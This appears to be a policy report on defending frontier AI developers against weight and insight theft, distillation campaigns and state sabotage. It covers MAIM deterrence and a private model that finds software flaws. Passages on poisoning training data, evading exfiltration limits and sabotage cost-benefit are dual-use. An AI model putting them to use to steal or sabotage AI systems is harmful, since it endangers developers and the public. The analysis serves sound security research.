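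In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put more than 100 security controls around its weights, including a rule that two people must approve access and early limits on outbound data of the kind described above. It designed these controls to stop attackers such as criminal gangs and corporate spies, but acknowledged that it had not designed them for the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised twice in 2025, uses RAND's levels as targets. The target is level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or take over AI research. These targets do not show what security the company has achieved, and outsiders cannot check either company's account.

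### Ideas leak more easily than weights

A developer's advantage also lies in knowing how to train a good model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Over a year, that has nearly the same effect as tripling a developer's supply of chips.

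Stolen insights would matter most to a rival short of chips. If the trend held, a country with a third of its competitor's computing power could make up most of the difference by stealing a year's worth of insights. These would also stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because they would help with every model the country trained afterwards.

Insights are harder to guard than weights because they can't all be kept in one place. They are in code, documents and chat messages, and in the heads of researchers and executives. Limiting outbound data doesn't protect a secret that fits in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to get at insights, and the experts they consulted rated recruiting or tricking people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Staff may also reveal an idea accidentally at a conference or over dinner.

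OpenAI had a leak of this sort in early 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum where its staff discussed their work. According to the New York Times, the company told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. Sony had called the FBI within hours. A developer that makes this judgement alone may be wrong, since under the cyber precedent it is the state's job to work out who is behind an attack.

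The main defence is to split knowledge up so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for insights, to match the five for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice, which they think most frontier developers may already follow. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme to spot dishonest insiders. At levels 4 and 5, a developer might have to put researchers in shielded rooms, vet them to government standards and restrict their travel and communication, and it might need the government's help. Many researchers would dislike working this way, and some would presumably leave.

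The RAND researchers say a company might reasonably aim for security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. That looks risky against a rival with good engineers, which can do more with a training method than with a model that will be out of date within a year. At level 2, any serious intelligence service could steal the method.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

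A rival without the weights or the insights can still distil a model by training its own on the model's answers. Developers commonly and legitimately distil their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

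Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. The resellers spread the developers' requests over many accounts and mixed them with requests from unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed one, another replaced it.

A larger campaign followed. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation. The operators used almost 25,000 accounts, so each averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A busy human customer might have as many, which helps explain why a developer has to look for patterns across accounts.

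In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, jointly warned about six Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models. They said that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

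American developers have a commercial interest in this explanation, because it suggests that their competitors' progress came from American work. Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. The developers also face lawsuits from writers and artists who say that American models were trained on their work without permission. None of this makes the figures for the number of accounts wrong, but they do not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

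Distillation is closer to an ordinary cyber problem than weight theft. It gives the rival only part of the model's ability and requires millions of queries, so the developer has many chances to notice and interfere. Some evidence suggests that interference works. The Business Times carried a Reuters report in which one person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay GLM-5.5. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects the method to become less reliable as detection improves. But it is as hard to take back what the rival has already learned as it is to take back a stolen file.

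The work of attribution has also shifted towards developers. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published its findings seven months before the three agencies issued their warning. A developer can do this because the rival has to send requests to the developer's servers. An intelligence service trying to steal the weights would not sign up for an account, so the developer could not identify it this way.

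Punishment is still up to the government, which has been cautious. Fortune (2026) noted that export controls can restrict chips and some software but cannot stop distillation, which needs only ordinary access to a model. The Commerce Department could put the companies themselves on a trade blacklist. But Freifeld reported that it held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though a government committee had judged the company a security risk. Since November 19, a new rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. That makes it harder for them to train on what they have copied, and would also make a stolen model harder to run.

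### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No one is publicly known to have broken into a leading developer's systems and stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. Both companies had already shared copies of their models, so neither case is much evidence of how well a developer can defend its own servers.

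The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one. A developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights, and one that does notice may prefer to keep quiet. A government that had a rival's best model would have good reason to hide it. The distillation campaigns suggest that the companies behind them didn't have Claude's weights in the spring of 2026, because a company that could run the model itself wouldn't need 25,000 fake accounts to query it. But an intelligence service might have the weights and not share them with those companies.

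Prosecutors have proved a theft of other material. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer whom they had charged in 2024.

### Why governments seldom punish spying

Deterrence by punishment is weakest against a theft that the victim may never discover. Roughly, a threat works only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is larger than what the thief expects to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-four chance that the developer notices the theft, the government traces it and the president decides to act. The penalty must then be more than four times the gain. Sanctions as light as those that followed the Sony attack would clearly be too small to deter the theft of one of the best models in the world.

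Governments are also reluctant to punish spying because they do it themselves. International law has no general ban on espionage. After the personnel office breach, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," he said, adding that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. The Obama administration chose not to blame China formally and imposed no public penalty. China later said it had arrested the hackers and called the breach an ordinary crime.

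American officials took commercial theft more seriously than spying for national security, and the 2015 understanding between Obama and Xi covered only commercial theft. The security firm FireEye later found that the Chinese groups it tracked were breaking into fewer companies, but the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the understanding.

The theft of model weights can fall on either side of that line, depending on how they are used. If a Chinese intelligence service copied an American model and used it to look for flaws in military software, that would be the kind of espionage both countries tolerate. If it passed the same file to a Chinese developer to improve its products, it would break the 2015 promise. The victim would see the same break-in either way, and proving what happened to the file afterwards would probably take a source inside the Chinese government or the developer.

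Distillation is even harder to classify. The developers get the model's answers through accounts rather than by breaking in, and American agencies do not say that Beijing orders them to do so. The promise not to "knowingly support" theft might cover a government that encourages the practice, but China could easily dispute that.

### The missing declaratory policy

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States has not said what it would do if another state stole a developer's weights or sabotaged its systems. A national security memorandum in October 2024 made protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority", but it set out no consequences for an attack. An adversary may reasonably conclude that the risk of attacking is acceptable. If the government then decides to retaliate, it faces the consequences of escalation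 when a warning might have deterred the attack.

To set priorities, Gekker and colleagues asked 14 experts from industry, government and civil society to score possible projects for importance. The experts put a national deterrence strategy near the top. It had the highest score, 46.89 on a scale that runs up to 100, but sharing threat intelligence with developers scored 46.75, and the experts disagreed about the deterrence strategy more than about the average project. A chapter heading in the paper ranks the strategy tenth, which contradicts the paper's own scores.

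The paper proposes two documents. The longer one, mostly classified, would set out how government agencies should respond to different kinds of attack. The other would be a short public statement, deliberately less specific, meant to influence what adversaries expect. No government office currently has the job of writing either. Outside researchers could help prepare for them by working out which responses would be proportionate to which attacks, what legal powers the government already has, and how rivals would interpret different threats. Just Security published a proposal for responding to distillation by using existing legal powers in escalating phases.

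Sorting attacks by seriousness seems the most useful of these tasks. The Solarium Commission's first condition for deterrence was that the other side must understand which behaviour will trigger a response. A threat to treat fake customer accounts as seriously as the theft of a model would be hard to believe, and it might make more important threats less credible too. The public statement could define the offences clearly without specifying the penalty.

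Gekker and colleagues warn that naming AI systems as strategic assets could encourage an attack by advertising their value and vulnerability. For the leading developers as a group, this seems a minor concern, since American officials have already publicly accused China of copying their models on an industrial scale. The concern is greater for a statement that singles out unreleased models or particular data centres, which would help a thief decide where to look. Such a statement could also make a rival more afraid of what the developer is building, and so more tempted to sabotage it.

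Persuading China to accept a ban on stealing weights would also be hard. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a ban would restrict Chinese spies much more than American ones. China accepted a similarly lopsided agreement in 2015, but only under the threat of sanctions.

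## Why might a rival state attack a developer for what it is about to build?

A rival state might sabotage an AI developer because the developer is good enough to build something the state wants to prevent. This would be a preventive attack, as Stuxnet was. The motive differs from that of a spy, who copies a model to gain from what the developer has already built. It also differs from the motive for attacking a power company, since the attacker doesn't care how good the company is at generating power.

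States have attacked private companies over what their work might make possible, at least in wartime. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment at Vemork, a plant in occupied Norway owned by the company Norsk Hydro. The Allies feared that Germany would use the plant's heavy water to develop an atomic bomb, though they had no quarrel with the company itself. The plant was running again within months, so American bombers attacked it that November. The following February, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock to Germany. Historians later found that in 1942 Germany had largely given up on building a bomb in time for the war.

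Since then, the best-known preventive attacks have hit state programmes, such as the Iraqi reactor Israel bombed in 1981 and the Iranian nuclear sites the United States bombed in 2025. A peacetime attack on a private company over a product it meant to sell to the public would be new.

### Why a promise may not prevent it

Two states both lose by fighting, so they would usually do better to agree on the result they expect from a war and not fight it. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may fight anyway. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms, but nothing will make it honour them once it is strong enough to ignore them. The rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

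Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins. Today each would win half the time, so war is worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), and both would do better with a peaceful split of 45 and 55. But in a few years one state will be so strong that its rival would win only one war in ten, which would make war worth nothing to the rival. The stronger state could then cut the rival's share from 45 to almost nothing, and the rival would have no better option than to accept. So the rival attacks now, and the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared.

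The rising state could try to compensate the weaker state in advance, and this may work if power shifts slowly. If the shift is large and sudden, the weaker state stands to lose more than anyone could give it today. As Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*, the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a large shift in power can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other.

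AI could cause such a shift if models took over most of the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months might then grow into one that nobody else could close.

### When sabotage pays

A simple condition describes the rival's choice. Sabotage pays if

s · q · L > a · r · R.

On the left, s is the chance that the sabotage works, q is the chance that the project would otherwise succeed, and L is what the rival would lose if the project succeeded. On the right, a is the chance that the victim traces the attack, r is the chance that it then retaliates, and R is the harm the retaliation would do to the rival.

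The table applies the condition to four attacks. All the numbers are invented.

| Attack | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a power company | 3 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8 | No |
| Cyberattack on a developer | 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8 | Yes |
| Quietly corrupting a developer's training data | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 | Yes |
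| Missile strike on a developer's data centres | 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27 | 1 × 0.9 × 500 = 450 | No |

The same threat of retaliation applies to the attack on the power company and the cyberattack on the developer, but it deters only the attack on the power company. A threat that has protected a government's electricity grid for years could therefore fail to protect an AI developer. To deter the cyberattack on the developer by threats alone, the government would have to raise the harm that retaliation would do to the attacker from 20 to more than 37.5.

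The rival's estimate of q matters just as much. At 30% it attacks, but below 16% it would leave the developer alone. One impressive new model could raise the rival's estimate from below 16% to 30%, even if no government changed its policy.

A missile strike does the most damage but is the easiest attack to deter, because nobody could launch one anonymously. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The attacks that are easiest to hide are likely to achieve less, which limits their appeal. Even so, quiet sabotage is the attack a developer should probably expect, because it can be worth attempting even if it seldom works.

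The condition leaves out the resources needed for the attack itself, which are very small for some cyberattacks. It also assumes that sabotage either stops a project or fails, though Vemork suggests that it often only delays one. If a successful attack delayed the project by six months, and the delay saved the rival only a fifth of its loss, the benefit in the second row would fall from 15 to 3 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. But a delay is worth much more to a rival that is close behind. Six months would be enough for the best Chinese open-weight model to catch up with the public frontier, if it really is only about three months behind. A rival that expects to steal the finished model also has less reason to sabotage its development, so better security against theft could make sabotage more attractive.

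### Could AI supply a decisive capability?

How much the rival stands to lose depends on what the finished model could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defined as a lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). A rival would also have reason to worry about a much less powerful model, such as one that could disable its air defences.

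Fearon doubts that AI can provide the kind of advantage Bostrom describes over a country with nuclear weapons. His chapter, in the same collection as Mueller's, starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, yet no one can safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a serious conflict between great powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

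To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. A first strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Fearon doubts that any planner, however intelligent, could give the country's leaders a reliable estimate of the chance of success. The defender could also make the job harder at little cost by adding decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks.

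A perfect defence looks no easier to build. Even if AI made missile defence work, an enemy could smuggle bombs in or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman takes a similar view of the contest between hiding and finding nuclear forces. Better sensors would help the searching side, but AI can also produce fake satellite images and steer drones that imitate submarines. Rehman expects the advantage to move back and forth, with short leads that are hard to measure.

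These arguments are strong against the idea that AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. They are weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, and they don't rule out losses short of conquest. Fearon accepts that the first country to use advanced AI well in battle might take territory that its enemy would not risk a nuclear war over, and Taiwan could become a test of that. A country that began to doubt its nuclear forces would probably build more of them, which would also be dangerous. So a loss of 100 may be too high for China or Russia, but an estimate near zero would be too low. In the cyberattack example, the loss would have to drop below about 53 before the attack was no longer worthwhile.

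The size of a country's lead matters as well as the level of its technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. Countries that fall behind can steal models or sabotage the leader to keep the gap small, so attacks on developers are part of the reason a decisive advantage is less likely.

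In the same paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game to show how the choice to race depends on the value of winning. In the first version, a country that races alone scores 4, two that both hold back score 3 each, two that both race score 2 each, and a country left behind scores 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. They then lower the score for racing together to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone to 3, because dominance is doubtful. With these scores, a country gains nothing by racing against one that holds back. The scores are assumptions, but two governments that agree about everything except the value of winning could reach opposite conclusions.

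Leaders make decisions before this debate is settled, and Mueller points out that deterrence depends on what they believe about AI and expect from it. If Chinese leaders thought an American company was about to make their nuclear forces useless, they might attack it even if Fearon is right. The Allies similarly attacked Vemork to stop a bomb that Germany was no longer close to building.

Forecasts from inside the field could encourage such beliefs. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved the median forecast for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is an AI so good at programming that a developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In its next update, the group shortened its forecasts slightly again and said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat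 more confident in them. Mueller, writing in 2025, did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people across a broad range of important work, before the 2030s.

These forecasts of AI capabilities don't answer Fearon's argument about submarines and smuggled bombs. But a foreign analyst who believed them would raise q and conclude that there was little time left for a preventive attack. Chinese analysts may not believe them. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.

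### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies, and each works on a different part of the condition.

Protecting a developer lowers s, the chance that sabotage works. A government or company can intercept attacks, hide or harden the targets, and spread the work over several sites so that no single loss stops it. These measures work whether or not anyone believes a threat or a promise. But someone has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can still choose whatever they leave exposed. An AI project depends on data centres, chip factories, power lines, software and researchers, and protecting a researcher from bribery takes very different measures from protecting a building from a missile. Mueller also counts strikes on the rival's means of attack as protection, though these could start the war that the strategy is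 supposed to prevent.

Threatening retaliation gives a rival more to lose by attacking. A response in kind may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in return for equal damage to the leader's. The United States would have to threaten something worse, but the worse the threat, the harder it is to believe that a president would carry it out over corrupted training data. American nuclear and conventional forces probably do deter a bombing campaign against data centres. They deter very little below some lower threshold of severity, and neither side knows exactly where that threshold is. A precise red line would make the threat more believable, but a rival could then safely do anything short of crossing it.

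Reassurance lowers L by making American leadership in AI easier to live with. Japan's leaders attacked a much stronger country in 1941 because they thought waiting would be worse, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might feel the same way if they saw themselves decisively losing the race. The United States could offer joint research or more openness about what its companies are building. It could even deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, to give a rival some insurance against American misbehaviour. Mueller does not expect reassurance to work easily with China at present. Rivals tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions, and they trust actions more than words.

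A country can't fully pursue all three strategies at once. Making data centres impregnable removes the rival's insurance, and sharing technology to reduce suspicion may give the rival better tools for an attack. Mueller therefore recommends measures that help one strategy and do little harm to the others. Better attribution is the clearest example, because it makes retaliation more likely without threatening a country that has not attacked. Spare capacity is another, because a second data centre is little more threatening than the first.

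China may not want to attack. It might prefer to let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, then copy what it can and put the technology to better use. In that case, sabotage would only interrupt its supply of technology to copy.

### Sabotage as the deterrent

Mueller treats sabotage as something to deter, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the fear of it to stop the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI and has since moved to Meta to lead its AI work.

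Under MAIM, each great power watches the others' AI projects. If one project looks close to giving its owner dominance, the other powers disrupt it. They would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Since every government expects this, none gains much by racing ahead. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

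Under MAIM, the attack comes before the project is finished, whereas in nuclear deterrence a country retaliates after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that it doesn't matter much whether the victim can tell who did it, because the prospect of losing the project is enough to discourage a state from pursuing it. They also think the threat is easy to carry out, because frontier data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, the developers' security is weak, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

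One group of objections concerns the red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no moment when a rival can say a company has crossed the line. By the time AI is obviously improving itself, it may be too late to stop the process. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on a line that the rival cannot monitor without inspections.

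Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter, noting that no one has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But the grid is a poor test. In the table above, an attack on a power company is worth 3 and an attack on a developer 15, so a vague threat that is enough to deter the first may be much too weak to deter the second. MAIM needs a threat that can stop a government from pursuing what it sees as the most valuable technology in the world.

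Other critics doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. A developer saves copies of a model as it trains, so after an attack it can go back to the last good one. MIRI adds that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games described in MIRI's essay, China and the United States regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well try to complete the project.

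Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined country, because defending against sabotage would take money and engineers away from research, and a government that refused all talks would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it gives up much of what MAIM originally promised. To put more at stake than a country's project, a rival would have to threaten its power stations or its army. MIRI thinks that would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of war.

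The critics also worry that a rival would attack too early, on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since the condition for a preventive attack doesn't depend on anyone having a theory of deterrence. But they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as self-defence, which would make an attack easier to justify when the intelligence was wrong.

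*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), gives some support to the claim that states are heading toward sabotage anyway. Root models the United States and China as players in a game. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but if the game is played only once, each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or a loss of control over AI.

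Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and puts a probability on each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- If so, it carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If it does, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The first two steps matter more to a developer. Together they imply a 42% chance that China would seriously disrupt American AI development, and in two-fifths of those cases the United States would not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney acknowledges that the steps affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

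MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the chips or large data centres that advanced AI needs, because a foreign government can see a building more easily than it can judge an algorithm. Countries would then also give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. In 2025 MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Given the condition, one possible answer is that rivals did not yet think any project was likely enough to succeed.

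### What private ownership adds

Under MAIM, a developer would have to stay vulnerable to attack. Delaney lists policies that would follow if a government preferred MAIM to a race. One is to build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Another is not to aim for the highest of RAND's five security levels, so that rivals could see what a developer was doing and try cyberattacks before resorting to missiles. A government might accept this for the sake of peace, but the company would be leaving its most valuable property open to theft, and its shareholders would bear the loss.

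Mueller warns that a powerful private sector can resist costly safeguards if it isn't convinced that it needs them. Keeping a spare data centre idle may be good for national security, but a company that is short of chips would rather use it to serve customers.

Private ownership causes the most trouble when a state tries to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a strategy they call restraint. They find that this commitment is hard to make credible. If AI made the country far more powerful, the penalties that now hold it to its promises might no longer deter it. Its leaders and their aims could also change, so even sincere promises might not last.

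Spending money to show good intentions would not help much, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would pay the same amount to avoid an attack. A deposit might work better: the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, agreeing that the host country would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also try to build models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret model lacked the restriction.

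Restraint looks more promising if the rival is uncertain to begin with. Suppose it comes to believe there is only an even chance that the United States would exploit its advantage. The rival's expected loss then falls from 100 to 50, and the benefit of the cyberattack falls from 15 to 7.5, just below its expected downside of 8. A promise of restraint therefore doesn't have to be fully believable to prevent an attack. It also might not have to last forever, if the rival expects to catch up.

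But the American government would be making promises about things it doesn't own. The chips for the deposit belong mostly to cloud companies, and the developers write the rules that their models follow. An inspector looking for secret models would need access to every large data centre in the country. If five developers each had to keep to an agreement, and a rival thought each was 90% likely to do so, it would see only a 59% chance that all five would. (That assumes each decides independently. Competition could make it worse, because one company that broke the agreement would put pressure on the others.)

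A developer could make its own promise, but its government might still buy the model or take control of it in an emergency. Because the developer and the government cannot make promises for each other, a rival would need to believe both to feel safe.

A rival may not see a private developer as separate from the state. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, was playing Go better than any human. A study by Xiao, which Patell and Guest quote, found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, even though DeepMind was based in London and AlphaGo played a board game. A rival has much better grounds for that conclusion today, since the Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

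Chinese leaders could instead decide that the companies really are independent. Mueller suggests that they might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that a private lab had developed. The United States would then look less dangerous, because the companies' progress might not add to American power. But Washington's promises would also be less credible, because it could not make commitments on the companies' behalf.

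What companies tell investors also influences what rival states believe. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military importance of AGI, but adds that the American government has little influence over this compared with companies trying to raise money. A chief executive who says the next model will change the balance of power may be talking to shareholders, but foreign intelligence services will hear it too.

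The threat of retaliation is also weaker when the victim is a company, because a rival may doubt that a president would risk a war over a private firm's servers. Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute describes this as a possible weakness in American deterrence that countries with more state control might exploit, and suggests that the government declare some private AI laboratories off limits. This would presumably make retaliation more likely. In the example, however, raising its chance from 50% to 90% increases the expected cost of the cyberattack only to 14.4, still below the benefit of 15.

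## What changes when the company itself holds the offensive capability?

A developer can be a source of attacks as well as a target, because a model that can find flaws in its owner's software can find them in anyone's. The cyber precedent rests on the assumption that states have the strongest offensive tools. That was still a reasonable view in April 2025. Lohn wrote then that private companies had the budgets and expertise to build AI systems that governments couldn't match, but that governments might keep their lead in offence because they had the best hacking teams, as well as classified data and tools that could make a model much better at breaking into networks. In the same paper, Lohn described a future in which the most capable models belong to one or a few organisations that decide who may use them.

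### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, a private company, announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. To use a flaw, an attacker still has to write a program called an exploit. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced them twice in several hundred attempts.

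Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, which its customers pay for. States built their hacking teams deliberately over decades, recruiting people and keeping their methods secret. A developer can now get a comparable capability as a by-product of making a better commercial model, and may not know it until it tests the model.

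Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations whose software much of the world depends on, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers found them. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic discussed the model with American officials but ran the programme itself. A company was therefore deciding who would get a head start on defence, a decision a government might expect to make.

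Fixing the flaws has been slow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. At the average rate of the first seven months, roughly 31 a month, maintainers would need another thirteen years to fix the rest. The real rate ought to rise, because many of the reports are probably recent and the ledger may lag behind the fixes. But a lot of open-source software depends on volunteers, who have to check each report, write a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything.

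A list of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing. Though no longer zero-days, the flaws are just as useful to attackers until the fixes arrive. A list of several thousand would fit in an email, while someone stealing a frontier model has to move roughly a terabyte. The National Security Agency (NSA) has suffered a similar loss. It had reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained some of its tools and published them in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but WannaCry and NotPetya still spread through that flaw.

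### Who decides whether to disclose a flaw

An American agency that finds a software flaw can tell the software's maker, which makes all its users safer, including the agency's foreign targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, at the risk that someone else finds it too. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which weighs the competing interests, or "equities," of different agencies.

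The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other agencies. Any of them with an interest has five business days to say so. If they can't agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides. The board includes the Pentagon and the CIA, but also Commerce, Treasury and State. It weighs how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how useful the flaw is for spying, and how disclosure would affect American companies and alliances. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to inform the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

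The process has weaknesses. Its decisions are secret, a president could rewrite the rules, and agreements with companies or foreign partners can restrict what the government discloses. But it makes the agency that wants to use a flaw argue with agencies that would rather see it fixed.

No American law requires a company to go through a similar process. Export rules limit what Anthropic may send abroad, but nothing requires it to report a flaw in someone else's software or consider the public interest first. Security researchers usually give a software maker about 90 days before they publish, but only by custom. Brokers have bought and sold zero-days for years, but the quantity Anthropic holds is new. According to an unclassified annual report, the whole US government disclosed 39 flaws through the equities process in the 2023 fiscal year, and Anthropic's ledger lists about 130 times that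 number.

Anthropic has good reasons to report the software flaws it finds, because its customers run the same software and its reputation depends on being careful. Another developer might instead reserve this work for paying customers, or pass a flaw to an intelligence agency that had given it a large contract, and outsiders would probably never know.

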